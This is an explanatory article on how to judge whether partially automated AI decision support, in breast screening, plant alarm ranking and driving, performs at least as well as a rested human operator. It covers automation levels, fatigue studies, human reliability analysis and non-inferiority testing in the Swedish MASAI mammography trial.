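# AI Decision Support That Automates Part of a Task: What It Takes to Match a Rested Human Operator

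## What it means to automate part of a task

AI decision support is software that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation for a decision. In partial automation, the software completes some steps or some cases of a job, and a person, the operator, does the rest. The operator might be a radiologist, a nurse, an inspector or a control-room engineer. A hospital or plant that adopts such a tool needs to know whether the work will be done at least as well as a rested, attentive operator would do it. That depends first on which part of the job the tool takes over.

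Breast screening is a medical example. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, according to ecancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial in which software first gave each mammogram in one arm a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the cases that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. The software also highlighted suspicious findings on the image. Radiologists still examined and judged every mammogram, but most women's mammograms had one reader instead of two.

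When a pump fails at a chemical plant, sensors may raise several hundred alarms within minutes. A ranking tool can put the alarms most likely to point to the cause at the top of the list and those that follow from it lower down. The engineer still works out what has happened, chooses a response and shuts the valves. The tool doesn't control any equipment, but its ranking determines what the engineer sees first, and an alarm ranked 140th will probably go unnoticed.

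### Stages and levels

The usual terms for partial automation come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages based on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In the control room, these are collecting the sensor readings, inferring which fault explains them, deciding to isolate the pump, and closing the valve. A designer can automate any of these stages without automating the others.

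Within each stage, automation comes in degrees. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies the model to farm robots, uses a ten-point scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 4 the machine proposes an option, which the person may take or ignore. At level 6 the machine gives the person a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out. At level 10 it decides and acts alone. Levels 4 and 6 can look alike on a screen because both show a recommendation, but if an inattentive operator doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 4 and goes ahead at level 6.

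The earlier stages need a different scale, because their output, such as a list of alarms, is not something a person can veto. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of automation in judicial decisions, grades information gathering by how much the computer processes the material before a person sees it. At the low level the computer displays the information and offers filters, at the high level it filters and prioritises what it displays, and at the full level it filters and prioritises without displaying anything. The alarm tool is at the high level. A plant that set it to suppress low-ranked alarms altogether would move it towards full automation for those alarms, without giving it control of any valves.

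The stages apply quite directly to clinical work. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* uses them to describe checking a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. Gathering the medication data belongs to the first stage, spotting discrepancies to the second, and deciding how to resolve them to the third. Updating the list or telling the care team falls under action. The mammography product fits less neatly because its two functions belong in different places in the model. The highlighted findings support analysis, while the sorting determines how many people will read the scan, which is a narrow choice and action.

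The same kind of software can also leave the person a different job. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result and the software served as an independent third reader. Any scan the software scored above a fixed risk threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In this study the software only added a check, whereas in the Swedish trial it also removed one.

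Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose stages and levels mainly by their effect on people, because automation changes the work left to them. For example, a radiologist who sees the software's marks may accept a wrong one even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Researchers disagree about how well the model predicts such effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where outcomes probably depend on more than information processing. It is therefore safer to use the model to describe what a tool takes over than to predict how its operators will perform.

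### The aviation regulator's levels

Aviation has a regulatory scale based on these ideas. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out the current version, which has four broad levels, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The finer divisions below come from the March 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, the most recent finalized issue.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the person using it |
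|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Supports gathering or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the choice between options | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full; can check every decision and stop every action |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks in real time | Partial; can still intervene in every action |
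| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when needed | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None; no person takes part |

In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft third issue of the guidance that extends it to Level 3. The draft keeps the sub-levels, according to an unsigned blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Binding rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, and that a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation.

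Both cases lie outside aviation, but EASA's scale can still be applied to them. Alarm ranking is easy to classify, because Level 1A expressly includes organising incoming information according to some criteria. Mammography is harder, because the level depends on how the task is described. EASA tells applicants to classify a system by its high-level task and to avoid splitting it into small functions. If the task is judging a mammogram, the software supports analysis and belongs at Level 1A. If the task is allocating readers, the software makes the allocation itself, which is closer to Level 2. In case of doubt, EASA wants the higher level.

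A more useful test may be whether anyone checks the output. Under the approach EASA described in September, a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on them unchecked, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk. One radiologist still reads a mammogram that scored 3, but unless somebody reviews the score, nobody checks whether two radiologists should have read the scan.

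### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

Whether relying on the tool is justified depends on how often it misses problems and how often it raises false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of problems that a reader or tool detects, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it passes. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the problem. A decision threshold is the score at which the tool's output changes what happens next.

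The people who run the mammography service choose the threshold, and the neural network is the same whichever one they choose. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes the software, Transpara, as producing a raw score from 0 to 98 and converting it to the 1-to-10 scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall on each step. A threshold of 10 therefore sends about one woman in ten to two readers. A threshold of 8 would send about three in ten and take correspondingly more of radiologists' time.

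Now take 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer. This is close to what *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* found among women attending an Australian service for the first time: 67 cancers in 7,533 women, or about 9 per 1,000. Suppose the screening has the sensitivity of 80.5% and specificity of 98.5% that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports for the AI-supported arm of the Swedish trial. In whole women:

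| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back for tests | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Not called back | 2 | 975 | 977 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 23 women called back, about 35%, have cancer. The specificity is very high, but there are so many healthy women (990) that the 1.5% of them called back outnumber all the women with cancer. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a tool that cleared every woman would be right 990 times in 1,000 and find no cancers. The differences are also small. Double reading without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8% in the same trial, so it would find 7.4 cancers among these 1,000 women instead of 8.05.

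Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *p* for prevalence. The share of alarms that are true is then

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

With *s* and *c* as above, 86% of alarms are true when prevalence is 1 in 10, but only 5% are true when it is 1 in 1,000. A tool that works well in a clinic for women with symptoms could therefore overwhelm a general screening service with false alarms, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they may not.

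Published error rates often mix these quantities up. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, cites 15 deployments of face recognition by the South Wales police, which caught 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. He calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, but that figure is the share of alarms that were wrong. Calculating the specificity would require the number of faces the cameras scanned. If they had scanned 500,000, the specificity would have been about 99.5%. Dietterich attributes the false alarms to the low threshold an agency has to set if it wants to miss no wanted person.

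The table also leaves out cases that never receive a score, and these can include cancers. At the Australian service, technical problems kept the software from scoring 296 of 7,829 mammograms. Five of those women turned out to have cancer, including two whose cancers were found between screenings.

### A rested person or the ordinary service

These numbers mean little without a human baseline, the measured or modelled performance of people on the same work. The choice of people matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, says that AI operating on its own must be at least as safe as "experienced, unimpaired humans" in realistic conditions, including hazards. For AI that people work with, HFES asks for safety at least equal to manual operation, both when the AI works and when it fails and the operator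 has to take over. HFES does not specify how rested the manual operators should be, so extending the stricter standard to partial automation requires a separate argument.

The reason to compare a tool with rested staff is that something other than the tool could produce the same gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers find 80 of every 100 cancers when rested and 70 after a long run of shifts, and that a tool finds 75. The tool finds five more cancers than the tired readers, but a rota that kept them rested would find ten more and need no software. A hospital that tests the tool only against its tired staff will buy it and may never learn that a better rota would have found another five. Testing against tired staff also rewards neglect, because a tool passes more easily when a service treats its staff badly.

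The opposing view is that the fair comparison is with the service people now receive. A patient whose scan comes up at the end of a long shift gets a tired reader, not a rested one. Better rotas also require enough staff. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that workload and a shortage of experienced breast radiologists make double reading difficult to sustain in several countries. There, the realistic alternative to the tool may be a single reader or a longer wait, and rejecting the tool because it falls short of an ideal would mean missing the five cancers it would have found. The Swedish trial made this kind of comparison, with standard double reading as the baseline. EASA applies similar logic to equipment when it asks that AI bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system.

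The second view is persuasive for a hospital deciding what to do next month, but it is a weaker guide to how good the tool has to be. A service that cannot hire has reason to adopt the tool that finds 75. It should still measure the rested operator's 80, because otherwise it cannot tell what it is giving up or when a change in staffing would beat the software. The rested baseline also matters in partial automation because the operator still does part of the work, and the tool does not make that operator less tired.

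### What high-reliability organisations add

An average, even against the right baseline, is a poor guide to the rare case that nobody foresaw. Dietterich turns to research on organisations that run dangerous technology to address such cases. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids avoid catastrophes. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed five traits to them.

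Such organisations are preoccupied with failure. They assume they have failure modes they have not yet seen, study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They resist simple interpretations and seek out people who will interpret the same event differently. A small group always monitors current operations closely and checks whether known inputs explain the system's behaviour. Teams practise handling surprises, and authority is flexible enough that anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

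Dietterich requires these traits of the person and the software together. Preoccupation with failure becomes a requirement that AI systems continuously check for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects in their own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings. To handle surprises, the systems should support improvised planning in place of fixed policies. He also wants the software to model its own expertise and the operators', so that it can route a problem to the right person. Under these requirements, the alarm tool would flag a combination of alarms unlike any in its development data. An engineer who found the crucial alarm in 140th place, just in time, would report the near miss even though nothing broke. The crew would rehearse working from the plain, unranked list.

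The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers studied organisations that were already avoiding accidents, so their work cannot establish that the five traits were the cause. In his short paper, Dietterich bases his argument on their findings and does not test a system. His most ambitious proposal is that AI should watch the team for complacency or hubris and have the power to halt operations. This would need a detector that raised few false alarms.

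His other conclusion is easier to accept. He argues that if the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable, nobody should deploy the tool, however good it is. A police force with time to check every face-recognition match might handle 2,451 false alarms, but an officer with a body camera has no time to check any match while facing someone who may be armed.

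## How reliably a rested person does the work

The earlier comparison of rested and tired readers used invented figures, and real ones are harder to get. In frequent work such as breast screening, researchers can count the errors people make on the job. Serious plant faults are too rare for that, so safety analysts estimate an error probability from tables and judgement. The driverless-car company Waymo simulates an attentive driver and puts the simulation through the same emergencies as its cars.

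### Breast screening readers at work

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women at English screening centres over a year starting in 2012. The 360 readers were radiologists, breast clinicians and specially qualified radiographers, each required to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. The screening software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since the last break, defined as 20 minutes without a decision.

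Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, so the sensitivity of the whole process, with two readers per woman, was about 81%. This is a good measure of what experienced readers achieve in ordinary service. The software recorded when they worked but not how they had slept, so the figure can't be taken as the performance of rested readers.

The researchers wanted to know whether readers suffer a vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and spot when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended 30-minute shifts for such work. Similarly, 2003 guidance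 for English cervical screening laboratories calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and a 2015 EU regulation limits continuous viewing of airport baggage to 20 to 30 minutes.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in cancer detection as readers worked through 200 women's mammograms, which takes about two hours at the median of 36 seconds each. False alarms became rarer. Readers wanted to recall 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates is 28,400 women called back. Readers also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1.

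The data came from a randomised trial, and in one arm the two readers worked through each session in opposite orders. Recalls fell with time in both directions, so easier cases late in a session can't explain the change. Recalls also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, which argues against a difference between readers, such as more cautious readers taking more breaks.

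A finding of "no significant fall" does not rule out a small one. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five extra women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, or 40 such steps, the best estimate is that the odds of detection fall by about 8% (0.998^40 ≈ 0.92), and the interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, did find a decline of about that size. After adjustment for time of day and weekday, correct detections fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the 10th position in a batch to 3.6 at the 200th. Between the 10th and 150th positions, sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9% and specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the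 other reader caught it, so cancers that both readers missed were left out. The sensitivities are therefore too high, but the trend is still informative and lies well within the English study's margin of error.

Signal detection theory helps to explain what changed. It separates how well a reader can tell cancer from healthy tissue, written *d′*, from how much evidence the reader wants before raising an alarm, written *c*. If *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

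*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity)

*c* = −½ [*z*(sensitivity) + *z*(1 − specificity)].

The Norwegian figures give a *d′* of 2.83 at the 10th position and 2.82 at the 150th, while *c* rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists could tell the two kinds of mammogram apart as well as before, but they had become more reluctant to call one suspicious. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour the same explanation for their own results. They suggest that the English readers were recalling so many women to begin with that a stricter threshold mostly removed false alarms.

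The baseline a tool has to beat therefore depends on when in a session it is measured. To match readers at the start of a session, a tool has to find slightly more cancers than it would to match them later, but it can raise more false alarms. A buyer who compares only sensitivity could reach the opposite verdict from one who compares only how many patients are recalled.

The laboratory findings may still apply to jobs other than reading mammograms. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas Mackworth's clock hand jumped whether or not anyone was looking. Screening readers also choose their own breaks and may be more motivated than laboratory volunteers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their result to apply to self-paced radiology and pathology, but not necessarily to other work. They cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which detection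 declined clearly over time only when the workload was high. A control-room engineer facing several hundred alarms cannot set the pace either, so the mammography result offers little reassurance about that job.

There is little field evidence for such jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, but only four observed real work. One was the Norwegian research. Two were on radar. The wartime report found a decrement but gave few details of its methods, and a later study of 16 operators found no decrement.

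### Time on task, sleep loss and time of day

Time on task is distinct from lost sleep and time of day, since a reader can be two hours into a session after a full night's sleep, or just starting at 4 a.m. after none. The screening studies deal mainly with time on task. Most research on shifts cannot separate the effect of the hour from that of lost sleep, because people who work at night have usually also slept badly.

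The clearest evidence that tired radiologists do worse comes from a small laboratory test by Hanna and colleagues, who asked 12 radiologists to look for fractures in bone X-rays. Diagnostic accuracy was 0.926 in the daytime condition and 0.806 after an overnight shift, on a scale where 1 is perfect (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019, *Fatigue in radiology*). The radiologists also took longer, averaging 24.8 seconds per case after a day shift and 35.9 seconds after a night shift (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*). Screening readers, however, became faster and more accurate overall as a session went on, so long sessions and lost sleep probably work through different mechanisms.

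The effect in that test may not be the same size in a hospital. Fifteen of the 20 X-rays showed a fracture, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn that radiologists behave differently when a test set contains an unrealistic number of abnormalities.

Hospital records also show more errors late in long shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared trainees' preliminary reports with the final versions and found major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours of long shifts, compared with 1% earlier on. Hanna and colleagues analyzed 2.9 million examinations and found that errors occurred on average about nine hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. Someone ten hours into a shift has been awake longer, has read more cases and may be working at a different time of day, so these figures can't isolate a cause. They show, however, that a baseline from the first few hours of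 a shift would differ from one that covered the whole shift.

The evidence on night work is mixed. Aquino and colleagues cite a large comparison in which major discrepancies affected 0.13% of X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans by day and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. Even this larger overnight increase is only 8 extra discrepancies in 10,000 scans. Injuries and accidents are about 1.3 times as common on night shifts across industries, and 1.81 times as common in hospitals, but these are different outcomes from errors in reading scans.

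Other studies found no decline in performance at night. Sammer and colleagues examined radiologists' errors that their peers had logged for teaching at a children's hospital. The error rate was highest between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. and lowest between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though the overnight radiologists read the most scans per hour. In part of the English screening data, women whose mammograms were read in the evening were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled, but cancer detection did not vary with the time of day.

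A study from Shanghai suggests why the results differ. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at 8,338 emergency reports that junior radiologists drafted and senior radiologists reviewed. The seniors made clinically relevant corrections to 25.09% of day-shift reports and 21.91% of night-shift reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. The night readers had at least 24 hours' rest beforehand, while the day readers had no special rest arrangements. After 2 a.m., the night readers also had only about 10 reports an hour, compared with 30 early in either shift.

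Rest and a light workload may have offset the effects of working at night in the Shanghai study, so its result doesn't show that night work is harmless. The result also depends on the reviewers, who worked shifts themselves and might have caught fewer errors at night. Most of the hospital studies have a similar weakness, since a discrepancy is recorded only if somebody notices it.

### Estimating error rates for a control room

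A plant might see the pump failure described earlier only once in several years, which is too rare to measure how often its engineers misdiagnose it. Nuclear and process plants instead use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a person will get a particular task wrong. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) sets out its most recent full revision.

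An analyst using SPAR-H first decides whether the task is a diagnosis or an action. A diagnosis starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01, and an action, such as operating a switch, starts with 0.001. The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, so the basic calculation is

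*P* = *P*₀ × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₈

where *P*₀ is the nominal probability and a multiplier of 1 means that the condition is normal.

Suppose an engineer has 30 minutes to work out which fault explains the alarms, and all eight conditions are normal. The probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01, or 10 in 1,000. Exhaustion raises the fitness multiplier. The 1995 version of the method used a multiplier of 25 for anyone unfit for duty, which gives 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, or 250 wrong diagnoses in 1,000. Now suppose an engineer who relies on the alarm tool would make 30 wrong diagnoses in 1,000. The tool would look excellent compared with the unfit engineer, but an engineer relying on it would make three times as many errors as the fit engineer.

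The evidence for the fitness multiplier of 25 is very weak. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced the method's numbers to their sources. The developers had "little empirical evidence" of distinct levels of impairment, so they chose a deliberately cautious value for fitness. The nominal 0.01 comes from an older handbook, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which gives it as the median probability that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The 1999 and 2005 revisions recalibrated several multipliers, so an analyst at a real plant should take the current fitness value from the 2005 report. With a multiplier of 5 instead of 25, the same calculation would give 50 wrong diagnoses in 1,000.

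The developers had no direct data on poor teamwork, so they gave it a multiplier of 10 by analogy with poor training and missing procedures. They later used expert judgement to set the multipliers for conditions that improve performance. Multiplying the values is also an assumption. With the 1995 values, an unfit engineer (25) with poor written procedures (5) would have an error probability of 0.01 × 25 × 5 = 1.25, which is impossible. Boring and Blackman note that the conditions may not act independently and that their effects may not multiply.

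*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method that the US regulator's staff developed.

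Human reliability analysis is still useful to a plant that is considering an alarm tool. It makes the analyst write down the engineer's working conditions, and it can suggest whether errors are closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. It can't support a claim that a tool with an error rate of 0.009 is better than a person with an error rate of 0.01.

### A simulated attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is not impaired and is watching the conflict, meaning the situation that will end in a crash unless somebody reacts. It estimates when such a driver would respond and what evasive action they would take. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe a driver who always performs consistently and is always attentive, and who "does not exist in the human population". NIEON is therefore a stricter standard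 than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, in the area where Waymo's system is designed to operate. In simulation, they replaced the drivers who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with Waymo's system and then with NIEON. The simulations produced 16 conflicts.

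| | Waymo's system | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The NIEON model reduced the severity of five of the six collisions it did not avoid. Waymo's system had a lower injury risk than the model in every simulated event.

The consistency across cases is encouraging, but the system prevented only two more collisions than the model. If the 16 conflicts were a random sample of such conflicts, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 51% to 90% for the system and from 39% to 82% for the model. Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper, so the company that built the system also defined the human model it had to beat and ran the comparison.

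The test is also limited because NIEON, the simulated human, copies the system's behaviour before the conflict, including its speed and position. If Waymo's car approaches a junction at 25 miles per hour, the simulated human does too, even if a careful person would have slowed to 15. The comparison therefore measures only how well each responds once a conflict has started. A car that drove into many avoidable conflicts could still do well, because the model would enter the same ones. The system also gets no credit for its good habits before a conflict, since the model benefits from them too.

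It is easy to make the same mistake when testing decision support. Suppose a plant tests its alarm tool by giving the tool's ranked list to both its own engineers and a simulated ideal engineer. If the tool ranks the crucial alarm 140th, both may miss it, and the test will not count the miss against the tool. The simulated engineer should start from the original, unranked alarms.

Waymo has since introduced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver (ReD). According to Waymo, NIEON focuses on when a person might react, whereas ReD also simulates how the person's beliefs change and whether they brake, swerve or do both. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains the research model behind ReD.

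At each moment, the simulated driver estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how quickly its image grows. Like a person, the simulated driver doesn't notice growth below a certain threshold. The model generates a set of paths that the other car might follow. It favours paths that obey the rules of the road until the other car breaks one, then gives more weight to rule-breaking paths. If the driver's current plan starts to look bad, the model adds up the evidence against it, which the researchers call surprise. The driver makes a completely new plan only when the total passes a threshold, which produces a human-like delay.

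The model evaluates a limited number of new plans, because people can't weigh many options in a second or two. It also allows 0.2 seconds for the driver's foot to move between the pedals. It then selects the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that in these situations depends mostly on avoiding a collision, keeping a safe distance, staying in lane and not braking or steering harshly.

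Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand until it matched human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car cutting across the lane. They then tested it with the same parameters in a third, where another car failed to give way at an intersection. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose. The third situation is the strongest evidence because the researchers had not fitted the model to it, but it is only one test, and the human data came from a driving simulator. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo.

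ReD could fix some of NIEON's weaknesses. Waymo reports that the model is fully automated and could run on thousands of scenarios, which would help with small samples. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine it. They will still need to check whose driving the model copies. Reproducing the behaviour of volunteers in a simulator would not show that ReD is a "careful and competent" driver, as Waymo presents it, unless the volunteers were careful and competent themselves.

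Mammography has the beginnings of a similar model. In the model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues draw on, a reader inspects the image one area at a time, raises an alarm if the evidence in an area passes one threshold, and stops searching when a second threshold is reached. They use the model to explain patterns across many readings, but a benchmark like ReD would also have to predict whether an attentive reader would have caught a particular cancer.

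### What a baseline has to specify

Testing a tool against "a rested operator" requires defining that operator first. The definition should start with expertise, but years in the job are a poor measure of it. In Shanghai, senior radiologists corrected 31% of the reports from colleagues with 13 years' experience but about 23% from those with four years or fewer. A minimum number of recent cases, such as the English requirement of 5,000 women a year, is easier to check. Expertise may also change the effect of fatigue. In an experiment that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, trainees' accuracy at finding lung nodules fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, but qualified radiologists' accuracy did not fall. The baseline should also include the date it was measured, since people who have used AI for years may have lost some of their skill.

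The time allowed can matter even more. THERP puts the probability that a control-room crew will not have diagnosed an abnormal event at 1.0 after one minute, 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour. A tool that matches a crew given half an hour could fail ten times as often as a crew given an hour.

The person also needs the information they would normally have. Radiologists often compare a mammogram with earlier ones from the same woman, and a test that withholds these will make the software look better than it is. Extra information has the opposite effect. Backmann and colleagues suspected that staff had sometimes told readers about suspicious cases in advance, so they excluded the first three readings in each batch from their main analysis. Most of the English centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed only first readings.

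Describing how rested a person is takes at least four numbers: hours of sleep, hours into the shift, time of day and position in the session. A reader's performance varies during a session even after a long break. In the English data, after at least eight hours away from reading, specificity was 95.3% over the first 30 cases and 96.5% between the 91st and 200th.

Finally, anyone setting the baseline must state whether it describes one reader or two, and which missed cases it counts. The single Norwegian reader's sensitivity of 88.6% is not directly comparable with the 81% of the English process with two readers, because the English figure includes cancers that appeared after screening and the Norwegian one leaves them out.

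For the alarm tool, a usable baseline might use engineers who have handled at least 20 simulated pump failures in the past year, have slept at least seven hours and are in the first four hours of a day shift. Each would work alone with the unranked alarm list and the plant diagrams, and would have 30 minutes to name the failed component.

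## Testing whether the tool is at least as reliable

After choosing a human baseline, a hospital or plant still has to show that the tool is not worse. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small study will find no significant difference between almost any two methods. Suppose a screening service uses a tool for 1,000 women and its usual readers for another 1,000, and each method misses two cancers. The observed miss rates are identical, but the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.14 to 7.1, so the tool could still be missing seven times as many cancers as the readers.

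In a non-inferiority test, researchers assume that the new method is unacceptably worse, and they drop that assumption only if the data rule it out.

### From outcome to verdict

Researchers first choose an outcome that measures the harm they are worried about, such as the number of missed cancers. Before seeing any results, they set a margin, which is the largest increase in that harm they would accept. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference or ratio in harm between the two methods. The new method passes if the harmful end of the interval stays within the margin.

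Take a margin of 20%, and a ratio in which values above 1 mean more harm from the new method. These are the possible verdicts, with invented intervals:

| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Non-inferior, and also better |
| 0.80 to 1.15 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
| 1.02 to 1.15 | Non-inferior, but measurably worse |
| 0.90 to 1.40 | Inconclusive |
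| 1.25 to 1.60 | Worse by more than the margin |

A very large trial can show both that a tool is slightly worse and that the loss is within the margin, as with an interval of 1.02 to 1.15. Several versions of a tool could each pass in this way while the service got steadily worse. An interval of 0.90 to 1.40 means only that the trial was too small to tell whether the tool is within the margin, not that the tool failed or nearly passed.

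### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, was a non-inferiority trial. Its outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning breast cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these tumours grow too late for any reader to have seen them, but that should affect both groups equally because the researchers assigned women at random. They set the margin at 20%, so the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's had to be below 1.20.

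Between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers and colleagues assigned 105,934 women to the two groups, and they excluded 19 from the analysis. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening was non-inferior because the upper limit of the confidence interval was below the margin of 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

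The result was close, and a short calculation shows how close. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. For rare events, the interval for the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

ln(82/93) ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) = −0.126 ± 0.297.

Converting back from logarithms gives 0.66 to 1.19, within 0.01 of the published limits. With two more interval cancers in the AI group, the same formula would have given an upper limit of 1.21, and the trial would have been inconclusive.

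The trial was also too small to pass reliably if the two methods were equally good. With about 93 interval cancers expected in each group, it would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. An 80% chance would have required about 470 interval cancers, or some 270,000 women, in each group. MASAI passed because the AI group did somewhat better than the control group, which may have been partly due to chance.

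Other results are consistent with this. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively and did not formally test the differences.

The gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not. The trial counted every interval cancer as a miss, so its figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

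Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra cancers detected were probably slow-growing tumours that a later screening would have found or that, in some women, would never have caused harm. Detecting any of these tumours raises sensitivity, but detecting harmless ones can't improve the interval cancer rate, which makes that rate the better main outcome. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

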